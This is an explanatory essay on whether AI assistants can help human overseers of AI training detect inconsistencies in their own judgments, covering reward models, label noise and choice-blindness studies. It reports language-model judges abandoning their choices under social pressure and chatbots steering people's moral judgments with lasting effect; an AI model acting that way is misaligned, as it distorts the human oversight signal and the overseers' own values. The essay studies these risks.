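# Can AI assistants help overseers find inconsistencies in their own judgments?

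## What an inconsistent judgment is, and what would count as helping

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to train AI systems, test them and set limits on their behavior. An overseer is a person whose judgments feed into that work, such as a labeler who compares two chatbot answers, an expert who reviews a model's output, or an author of the rules a model has to follow. Overseers contradict themselves by rating the same answer differently on different days, or by applying a principle to one request but not the next. An AI assistant could catch some of these inconsistencies by comparing a person's judgments and pointing out where they conflict. But it could also persuade the person to adopt its own opinion, and the person's judgments would look more consistent either way.

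### Where human judgments enter

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify human judgments at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and criticize researchers for hardly examining them. Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026), so the mistakes people make under time pressure end up in the trained system.

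The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people's recorded preferences favor. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Labelers then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in the labelers' place. Finally, the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often use that check as the reward. They still use RLHF for qualities that a computer can't check this way.

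The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Every answer gets a single number, its score $s$, and the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training finds scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developers compute a penalty, $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows, and they minimize the average penalty.

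Other judgments are written, such as reviewers' assessments of a model's medical advice or code. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model judges outputs against them. Even simple labeling depends on rules that someone wrote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, and settled edge cases in a chat room. They also counted it against job applicants if their labels matched the researchers' less than 75% of the time. If the researchers' own judgments were inconsistent, this screening would have favored labelers with the same inconsistencies.

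### Preferences that no scores can fit

Suppose a labeler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model makes each of these choices more likely than not only if its scores satisfy $s_A > s_B$, $s_B > s_C$ and $s_C > s_A$. The first two inequalities give $s_A > s_C$, which contradicts the third, so no set of scores works.

Training still produces scores for the three answers. The differences between them, $d_1 = s_A - s_B$, $d_2 = s_B - s_C$ and $d_3 = s_C - s_A$, always add up to zero. Because the penalty $-\log \sigma(d)$ is convex (its graph curves upward), the three penalties have their smallest total when every difference is zero. If the data contain each of the three choices equally often, the best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The reward model makes the same predictions for a labeler who always repeats these three choices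 as it would for one who chooses by tossing a coin.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If there are no ties, a reward model of any kind, Bradley–Terry or not, can represent a set of pairwise majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so an auditor who has the majority preference for every pair only needs to check triples. But a cycle in a group's preferences is not evidence that any individual contradicted themselves. If a third of labelers rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each labeler is consistent. Liu and colleagues assume that individuals never have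 cyclic preferences, because they think it would be impossible to align a model with even one person who did.

### Five ways to contradict oneself

A person's judgments are inconsistent when they cannot all hold, given a rule or principle the person accepts. There are at least five kinds of inconsistency.

- A person can judge the same item differently over time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a labeler who rated one exchange, a "Hello" with a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
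- Judgments can shift across wordings. A labeler in another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for much the same sabotage in different technical language.
- Choices can run in a cycle. Take a labeler who picks the clearer of two answers when they are about equally accurate, and the more accurate one when the gap is wide. If A is the clearest and least accurate, C the reverse, and B in between, this labeler picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to just this situation, where different attributes decide different comparisons.
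- A verdict can break the person's own principle. A doctor who holds that safety comes first prefers the answer that the same doctor has just scored as the more dangerous of the two.
- A verdict can fail to match its stated reason. A reviewer writes that the first answer won because it cites its sources, when the first answer cites none and the second cites three. (In the extreme case, choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice and often go on to give reasons for it.)

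Under this definition, a judgment is inconsistent only if it conflicts with a rule the person accepts. The labeler torn between clarity and accuracy is therefore inconsistent only if they accept that "better overall" should put answers in an order. Most people would accept that when asked, but some researchers wouldn't insist on it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) treats cyclic preferences as a real pattern in human feedback that single scores wrongly exclude and a better model of preferences should represent.

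The doctor's case raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 comparisons of AI answers to clinical questions from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy, so we can count how often a clinician chose the answer with the lower safety score. Surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own safety scores did. Elhassan and colleagues then reversed every choice that contradicted the clinician's scores and refitted the ranking of models. This assumes that the score was right and the choice wrong. That is probably true in many cases, but a clinician might have thought a one-point difference in harmlessness too small to outweigh a much clearer explanation, and nobody asked the clinicians about these choices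 afterwards.

### Premises that stay unstated

A recorded judgment nearly always leaves out some of the reasoning behind it, so two sound judgments can look contradictory. Suppose a labeler approves an answer stating the maximum adult dose of a painkiller, then rejects the identical answer in a conversation where the user had mentioned a two-year-old. The labeler's rule was to approve adult doses only for adults, and once that rule is written down, the judgments no longer look contradictory. An assistant that flagged the pair and pushed the labeler to judge both answers the same way would be asking them to give up a good distinction.

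An unstated premise can also hide a contradiction. Suppose a rulebook's author writes that a model must never share a user's private conversations with a third party, and elsewhere that it must give parents a full account of what their child has asked. These rules conflict if the author believes that children count as users and parents as third parties. Asking the author about those beliefs would expose the conflict, but comparing the two rules alone would not.

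An assistant that looks for inconsistencies has to ask people about their premises as well as compare their verdicts. When asked, people can invent a premise to save face. One check is to apply that premise to other cases and see whether the person still accepts it.

Some premises are about what a word means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each labeler applies their own reading consistently, consistency tests will detect no problem.

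### Consistency is not accuracy

A labeler who always prefers the longer answer can avoid all five kinds of inconsistency and still often be wrong. Because lengths can be ordered, the labeler's preferences never form a cycle. The labeler gives the same verdict on the same pair a month later, and rewording the instructions changes nothing. If the labeler openly believes that longer answers are better, the verdicts also match the labeler's principle and stated reason. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by giving longer answers higher scores. But the labeler is right only when the longer answer is better. If that is true of 60 pairs in 100, a colleague who reads the answers and gets 75 right is more useful, even if they sometimes contradict themselves.

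Inconsistency does imply error when a question has two possible answers and only one is correct, because a person who gives both on different days was wrong once. If a labeler reverses 30 of 100 such choices on a second pass, their average accuracy over the two passes is at most 85%, since they can be right on all 70 stable choices but only half the time on the other 30. Removing the contradictions raises this maximum but doesn't show which answer to keep. A labeler who settles on the wrong answer every time becomes perfectly consistent and less accurate.

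The labeler who counts words exaggerates a real tendency. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Bias Substitution* that reward models trained on human choices commonly come to reward length, and that this habit is awkward to remove. When they trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers, its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The experiment concerned reward models, not people, so it is only suggestive here. Still, it is a reason to measure the quality of someone's judgment after a correction, not only whether the targeted habit went away.

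### Values corrected by reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treats people's direct answers as imperfect evidence of their values, an approach that much later work builds on. The paper wants AI systems to follow human values, which it describes roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Direct answers fall short of that target because people have cognitive and ethical biases, they lack relevant knowledge, and some questions need more thought than anyone has time for. The paper instead aims for the answer a person would give if someone pointed out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases, supplied all the relevant knowledge, and gave them as long as they needed. Philosophers call the end state reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and verdicts fit together after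 each has been revised in light of the other.

In practice this means changing the question from "Do you prefer A or B?" to "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?", and somebody has to supply the argument. Irving and Askell had in mind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They expected debate to improve the verdicts of a biased judge who is willing to adjust when shown the bias, and to worsen those of a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because that judge would reward the debater who confirms it. They guessed that some threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, but called this only an intuition and said they didn't know which side of it most people fall on.

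They also quoted a warning from the economist Robert Sugden, who denied that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such agent, different sequences of help may lead the same person to different corrected values, and much depends on what "suitably" means. This is probably the hardest objection the program faces, and experiments can only work around it.

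Irving and Askell worked around this by starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that builds on their paper, also assumes that each output has a quality someone could in theory determine. It asks whether people with AI helpers tend to ignore the help or follow it uncritically.

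### Counting revisions where the answers are known

When someone knows the right answers, they can test an assistant by counting helpful revisions, which change a wrong judgment to a right one, and harmful revisions, which do the reverse. The gain in accuracy is the number of helpful revisions minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of items.

Suppose an overseer judges 100 yes-or-no items and gets 70 right. An assistant objects to 30 of those judgments, 15 of them right and 15 wrong.

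| How the overseer responds | Objections accepted | Helpful revisions | Harmful revisions | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every objection | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Yields every time | 30 of 30 | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Yields on 12 wrong and 3 right judgments | 15 of 30 | 12 | 3 | 79 |

The overseer who accepts every objection changes 30 judgments and gains nothing. The overseer who reaches 79 accepts half as many objections, and the whole gain comes from telling good objections from bad ones.

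*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance on AI. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move toward the AI's answer on a continuous scale. An overseer who always yields would score higher on both than one who tells good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, objects that agreement and switching alone do not show whether people should have followed the advice.

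Net accuracy can also mislead. If the assistant had objected to 25 wrong judgments and 5 right ones, an overseer who yielded every time would have reached 90 right answers without thinking about any of the objections. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where the AI was right on 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The second group responded appropriately more often, on about 67% of trials against 62%, but only because they followed the AI more. If the AI had been right half the time, the same rates would have put both groups at about 56%.

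In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) estimated how often AI help corrected people's answers and how often it made right answers wrong. They analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models from 2024. With the stronger model, people went from wrong to right on an estimated 29% of tasks and from right to wrong on 8.6%. With the weaker model, the estimates were 25% and 12.3%. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Results were worse in an older dataset of 1,621 people who received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. There, people with the AI showed over-reliance, meaning they accepted its view when it was wrong, and did worse than people alone on every item it got wrong.

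### Testing for steering where they are not

Many judgments that matter in oversight can't be checked against a known correct answer. For these, we can ask whether the reviewer would have made the same revision with an assistant that held the opposite opinion. If the reviewer settles a contradiction the same way whichever side the assistant favors, the revision is plausibly the reviewer's own. If the reviewer adopts the assistant's side in both cases, the assistant is steering, meaning that its opinion or presentation is causing the change, whether or not the opinion is right.

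Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, effectively ran this test. Their subjects read advice from ChatGPT on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. When the advice came with an argument, 70% of those advised to push judged pushing right, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Because the advice was randomly assigned, the gap implies that at least roughly 43% of people would have reached the opposite verdict if given the opposite advice. The gap was no narrower when ChatGPT gave only a recommendation (77% against 23%), so the arguments probably don't explain the effect.

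The test counts steering toward a true answer as steering, even though the overseer may be better off for it. A revision can also pass the test and still be wrong, since the labeler who loves long answers would pass easily.

A further check is whether the person stands by the revision later, away from the assistant. If they drop it within days, it wasn't much of a correction, but a lasting change may not be one either, because the effects of persuasion can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. Where the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1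 and then to 7.0. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so asking them whether they had been influenced would not have revealed much.

The chatbot pushed down initial ratings above five, the midpoint of the scale, and pushed up those below it, choosing a direction at random only for ratings of exactly five. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, so they might have moved without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness. The two checks work best together because we have much more reason to treat a revision as the person's own if it persists and would have occurred under the opposite advice than if it only persists.

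Both checks also need a comparison group that judges again without an assistant. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first marked as strong and 58.6% of those they had marked as slight. If an assistant had been present at the second session, it could easily have been credited with, or blamed for, changes that people would have made anyway.

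## Preference labels that change, and labelers who do not notice

When a labeler judges the same pair of answers differently on two days, asking which judgment they meant works only if people can recognize and explain their own judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested labelers seconds after they made a choice, and few objected when the screen showed the wrong choice.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

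Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels. Participants read a conversation and two possible AI answers side by side, and picked the better one. On ten of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them a single answer on a second page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked for a reason. On four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and left out the other answer, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read.

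Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. This is close to the result of the original 2005 choice-blindness experiment, where people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces.

Wu also used language models to sort the reasons by which answer they fit, and checked the results by hand. Of the reasons, 42 (21%) fit the substituted answer, 69 (34.5%) fit the answer the participant had really chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were vague enough to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it". One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

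So the 91% of swaps counted as undetected include different kinds of cases. Only the 42 reasons in the first group are clear defenses of a rejected answer. People whose reasons fit their original choice may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards, though the questionnaire may have prompted some of them. Wu replies that silence has the same effect on the data whatever its cause.

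The materials probably made the swaps easier to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of their choices were probably close calls. Wu also excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording, so some of the swapped answers could have been fairly similar. The task did not record how strongly participants preferred an answer, so we can't tell whether people notice more swaps when they care about the choice.

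The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary labeling involves no swaps and most platforms store the click without asking for a reason. The figure is more relevant when someone later makes a claim to a labeler about what the labeler chose.

### AI judges told they chose the other answer

Developers often use language models in place of human labelers, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model judged 200 pairs and explained its choices. In one condition, the experimenter calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. In another, the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering.

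Nine of the models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Social pressure had a much larger effect, with the median model abandoning its choice in 91.4% of trials after someone disagreed with it. That median covers the thirteen models with clean data, because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two. Models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned that choice under social pressure.

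These models had an advantage over the human participants, because their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu reduced the first reply to a bare label, only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse at rejecting false attributions, and six stayed near perfect. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case, going from accepting 1.5% of false attributions to accepting 51.7%. Models also accepted more false attributions when their original choice disagreed with the dataset's human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

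### How many wrong labels halve the reward signal

Wu then randomly flipped labels among HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred answer scores than the rejected one, on average, on unaltered test pairs. Flipping 16.3% of the training labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell much less. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5.

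The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this gap. If labelers choose answer A with probability $p$, and someone flips a fraction $s$ of the labels at random, A wins in the altered data with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $s$ is below 50%, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so a well-fitted reward model still ranks the same answer first, but with a smaller lead. A lead of two points corresponds to $p \approx 88\%$. With 20% of labels flipped, $p'$ is about 73%, which corresponds to a lead of one point. Random errors can therefore halve the lead without changing any ranking.

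Errors do more damage when they cluster on close pairs, where labelers are presumably least sure. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Noise also made the reward models depend more on length. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about preferences, yet the smaller model still tended to score longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

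Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. Measured with a reward model trained on the original labels, the benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

We can roughly estimate how many real labels go wrong in this way. Suppose every labeler has a settled preference about each pair and departs from it by accident with probability $e$. Two judgments of the same pair then differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 32% of their choices after three days, which gives $e = 20\%$. That falls inside Wu's range, but the comparison is loose because ten people is a very small sample and Wu estimates that HH-RLHF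 already contained 10–15% noise before the added flips. The calculation also assumes settled preferences, which labelers may not have.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption. They place ratings on a range, from those that give no information about a person's values to those that give a great deal, and suggest treating each kind differently.

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. In labeling, the sign is a large change on an identical item that gives no reason for a strong view. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude these ratings or give them less weight.
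- A constructed preference is one that the labeler puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. It tends to shift with wording or context. One labeler gave a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such ratings carry some information, but the question needs improving.
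- A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example from fatigue or confusing instructions. One labeler gave 47 points, and on another occasion 1 point, to an "answer" that only repeated the user's question. The remedy is to repair the task or screen the labelers.
- A genuine preference survives repetition and rewording, fits the person's ratings of related items and predicts what they actually choose. These ratings are the ones to train on.

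An auditor can test for these signs by repeating items, rewording them, changing their order, and comparing ratings of different items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first two methods on existing data.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and counted 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of the 136 contained identical answers, and the answers in the rest may have differed in quality. In 44 of the 65, the answers also came from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

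They based this classification largely on content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in the first category because nobody could plausibly hold a strong preference about them, so it isn't surprising that content type predicted the category so well. Because they classified only inconsistent cases, we can't use the 25 non-attitudes to estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

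The audit of PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, tested whether wording affected the ratings. The researchers picked seven pairs of similar requests and judged the two requests equivalent in three of the pairs. In those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24.2% for requests to sabotage a reactor. In each of the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful, but people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other 7.9% of the time. One labeler gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

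A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. One app question asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps". Someone who thinks detailed steps are riskier could consistently rate the second higher. (That wouldn't explain the labeler who gave the first question 93 and the second 12.)

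### What removing inconsistent labelers changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five PluriHarms labelers, who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. Removing labelers with above-median inconsistency flipped the decision for 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, 17 decisions flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

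"Inconsistent" has a special meaning in this result. The researchers grouped requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm and computed, for each labeler and theme,

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of the labeler's ratings}}$$

A high ratio need not involve a contradiction. For example, five privacy requests might range from finding an official's office address to tracking a former partner. A labeler who rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 has a large variance within the theme, while one who rates them all 90 has none. The first labeler may be carefully applying a rule about severity.

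The more consistent half of labelers also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the other half therefore made the panels stricter, and PluriHarms has no independent measure of harm that could show whether the panels also became more accurate. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of labelers matters, but much weaker evidence that labelers with a low ratio make better judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labelers by this ratio would improve a reward model.

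### A steady misreading of "helpful"

Repeating and rewording items can't reveal that a labeler always reads "helpful" in the same unusual sense. Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit. One answer gives the deadline and the right form, and the other offers sympathy. A labeler who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" picks the sympathetic one every time.

The labeler gives item $x$ the rating $r(x, c)$ under condition $c$, which covers the date, the wording and the order. Repeating or rewording an item tests whether $r(x, c_1) = r(x, c_2)$. For this labeler, the two ratings match because both measure how comforting the answer is. They would also match if the labeler consistently rated any other quality in place of helpfulness.

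Finding the mistake requires other people's answers or different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest differential item functioning, a method from psychological testing that looks for items two groups answer differently even though their members are similar on the quality being measured. This can reveal a reading that a whole group shares. For one unusual labeler, it is probably easier to ask what they think "helpful" means, or to collect separate scores for accuracy and warmth. Comparing the labeler with the majority would also flag people who understand the word but disagree.

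### Predicting a labeler from ten labels

A language model can look for conflicts between labels on different items, so no item needs to be labeled twice. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, introduces such a method for labels of offensive speech.

1. Take one labeler's ratings of social media comments, reduce each to "offensive" or "non-offensive", and randomly select ten as examples.
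2. Give these ten comments and their labels to a language model (Mistral-7B-Instruct in the main experiments), and have it predict the same person's label for each remaining comment.
3. Compare the predictions with the person's actual labels using the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of predicted cases that are right, with recall, the share of actual cases that the model finds, and runs from 0 to 1.
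4. Remove every labeler whose score falls below a threshold.
5. Recompute the majority labels for Democrats, Republicans and Independents, and test how well the language model predicts them.

At a threshold of 0.45, the method kept about 70% of labelers in one dataset and 55% in the other, along with more than 80% of the comments in both. The language model then predicted the groups' majority labels better in almost every case. The method also beat CrowdTruth, an older technique that rates labelers partly by how well they agree with others. For Democrats, its F1 score was 0.696 against CrowdTruth's 0.669 in one dataset and 0.616 against 0.449 in the other. In principle, a labeler with a minority view can pass this test by applying that view consistently, whereas a method based on agreement would penalize them.

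However, ARTICLE measures how predictable people are, and its evaluation is partly circular. The researchers removed people whose labels Mistral could not predict, then found that Mistral predicted the remaining data better. They did not check whether the removed labels were wrong. In the larger dataset, labelers typically rated sets of 20 comments, so a person's score was often based on about ten predictions. The choice of model also affected who was flagged. When each model flagged the lower-scoring half of labelers, about a fifth to a quarter of the people flagged by one model were not flagged by another.

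One of the examples shows how a flag can go wrong. A labeler marked as offensive a comment that opposed government control of abortion but also expressed disapproval of abortion and called the "rioting" over it ridiculous. The same labeler accepted another comment that opposed government control and insulted abortion's opponents. Dutta and colleagues present this as inconsistent because both comments oppose government control. But a labeler who takes offense at criticism of abortion or of the protesters could reject the first comment and accept the second without contradiction. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency. Asking the labeler might have settled this case.

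### Drop, reweight or ask

Suppose an audit finds that a labeler preferred A to B on Monday and B to A on Thursday. ARTICLE removes all of an unreliable labeler's labels, including the sound ones. A narrower filter would discard only the two conflicting labels. Either way, the developers never learn why the judgment changed.

The second option is to keep the labels but give them less influence. Each comparison $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and training minimizes

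$$-\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen},i} - s_{\text{rejected},i})$$

If the labeler's two conflicting choices each get a weight of 0.5, they still pull equally hard in opposite directions. Together they push the two scores closer, but half as strongly as before. This limits the damage from a bad label but does not show which label was bad.

Some methods try to resolve inconsistent labels by estimation. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each labeler is and infers a hidden correct label from their noisy choices. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks labels against reward models and AI judges. When choices form a cycle, it corrects or down-weights those that conflict with a trusted reward model. These methods handle large datasets cheaply. But a corrected label may be one the labeler never gave and would reject,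 and if the models share a bias, the correction will spread it.

The right weight also depends on why the person changed their mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. The 404 participants in the analysis changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some also came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have been tired, in which case their early choices deserve more weight, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone. They suggest pointing out the inconsistencies to some participants.

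This third option, returning the conflict to the person, has a long history in decision analysis. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) restates the traditional rule that insufficiently consistent comparisons "should be repaired by the expert or excluded from the process". A method in *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) uses an optimization program to find the smallest sets of statements that prevent a consistent solution. Decision makers then choose which statements to give up. In a cycle of three preferences, for instance, giving up any one would be enough. The method doesn't tell them which to choose, but the calculation can't continue until they give something up.

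*Co-Refine* (Jeyaganthan, Becker and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match for an AI assistant. It is a tool for researchers who sort interview passages into categories, called codes, and it is designed to check each new coding decision against the same person's earlier ones. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how similar the new passage is to the average of those already under that code. It flags the decision if the similarity is below 0.65. Once a code contains ten passages, the software also compares the five oldest with the five newest to detect a gradual change in how the person uses the code. A language model then explains the result in plain language, and the researcher can act on the alert or dismiss it.

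This returns the decision to the person, but the alerts also recommend an action and list alternative codes, so the reconciliation isn't neutral. Jeyaganthan and colleagues tested the software on artificial data and had five people try it, focusing on usability and perceived value. They did not measure whether anyone's coding became more accurate or moved toward the model's suggestions. Co-Refine also deals with research interviews, not the preference labels used in RLHF.

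*QuanReview* (2026) is closer to ordinary labeling. It compares people's labels of text passages with a language model's and sends disagreements to human annotators. But because these disagreements are between a person and a model, annotators may revise a label only because they saw the model's suggestion.

Working out how to ask labelers about their conflicting ratings is probably harder than paying for it. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, at 50 cents per rating. If 32% of those 500 repeats conflicted, asking labelers to review the conflicts at the same price would cost another $80. Thinking through a conflict takes longer than giving a rating, but even at ten times the price the reviews would cost $800.

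### Showing the original record

An assistant that tells a labeler "You preferred the first answer on Monday" makes the same kind of claim as Wu's second page. If the claim is wrong, the labeler may well accept it, and may also give a sensible reason for a choice they never made. The assistant could then record that reason as one of the labeler's principles. A labeler asked about last Monday would probably remember less than Wu's participants, who had made their choices moments earlier.

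An assistant can make such a mistake without intending to deceive. It might confuse two answers whose positions changed between sessions, or summarize an old comment badly. The data can also be wrong. Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

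A false reminder can have lasting effects too. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice favored it in later choices, and people who accepted reversed political answers as their own shifted their voting intentions. A labeler could therefore stand by a judgment weeks later because an assistant had wrongly attributed it to them.

The tool should therefore show the original record before pointing out a contradiction. The record should include the full conversation, both answers in their original order, the choice, the date, the instructions in force at the time, and any reason in the labeler's own words. Showing both answers matters because Wu's page left one out, which removed the easiest way to notice the swap. The labeler should also be able to say that the record is wrong.

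Co-Refine gets part of this right by keeping an edit history that users can't alter. But it has a language model write a definition of each code, based on up to 30 passages the researcher has already coded, and uses that definition in later checks. The definition may be a fair summary, but the researcher didn't write it. An alert that relies on it should also show the passages.

Even an accurate record of an earlier judgment could influence the new one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that language models became more confident in an answer, and changed it less often, when they could see that they had given it earlier. The models changed their answers more often when the experimenters replaced the displayed answer with a wrong one, so they weren't simply copying what they saw. If people react similarly,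 the assistant should ask for a fresh judgment of the pair before showing the old one.

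## Showing people their own contradictions without giving an opinion

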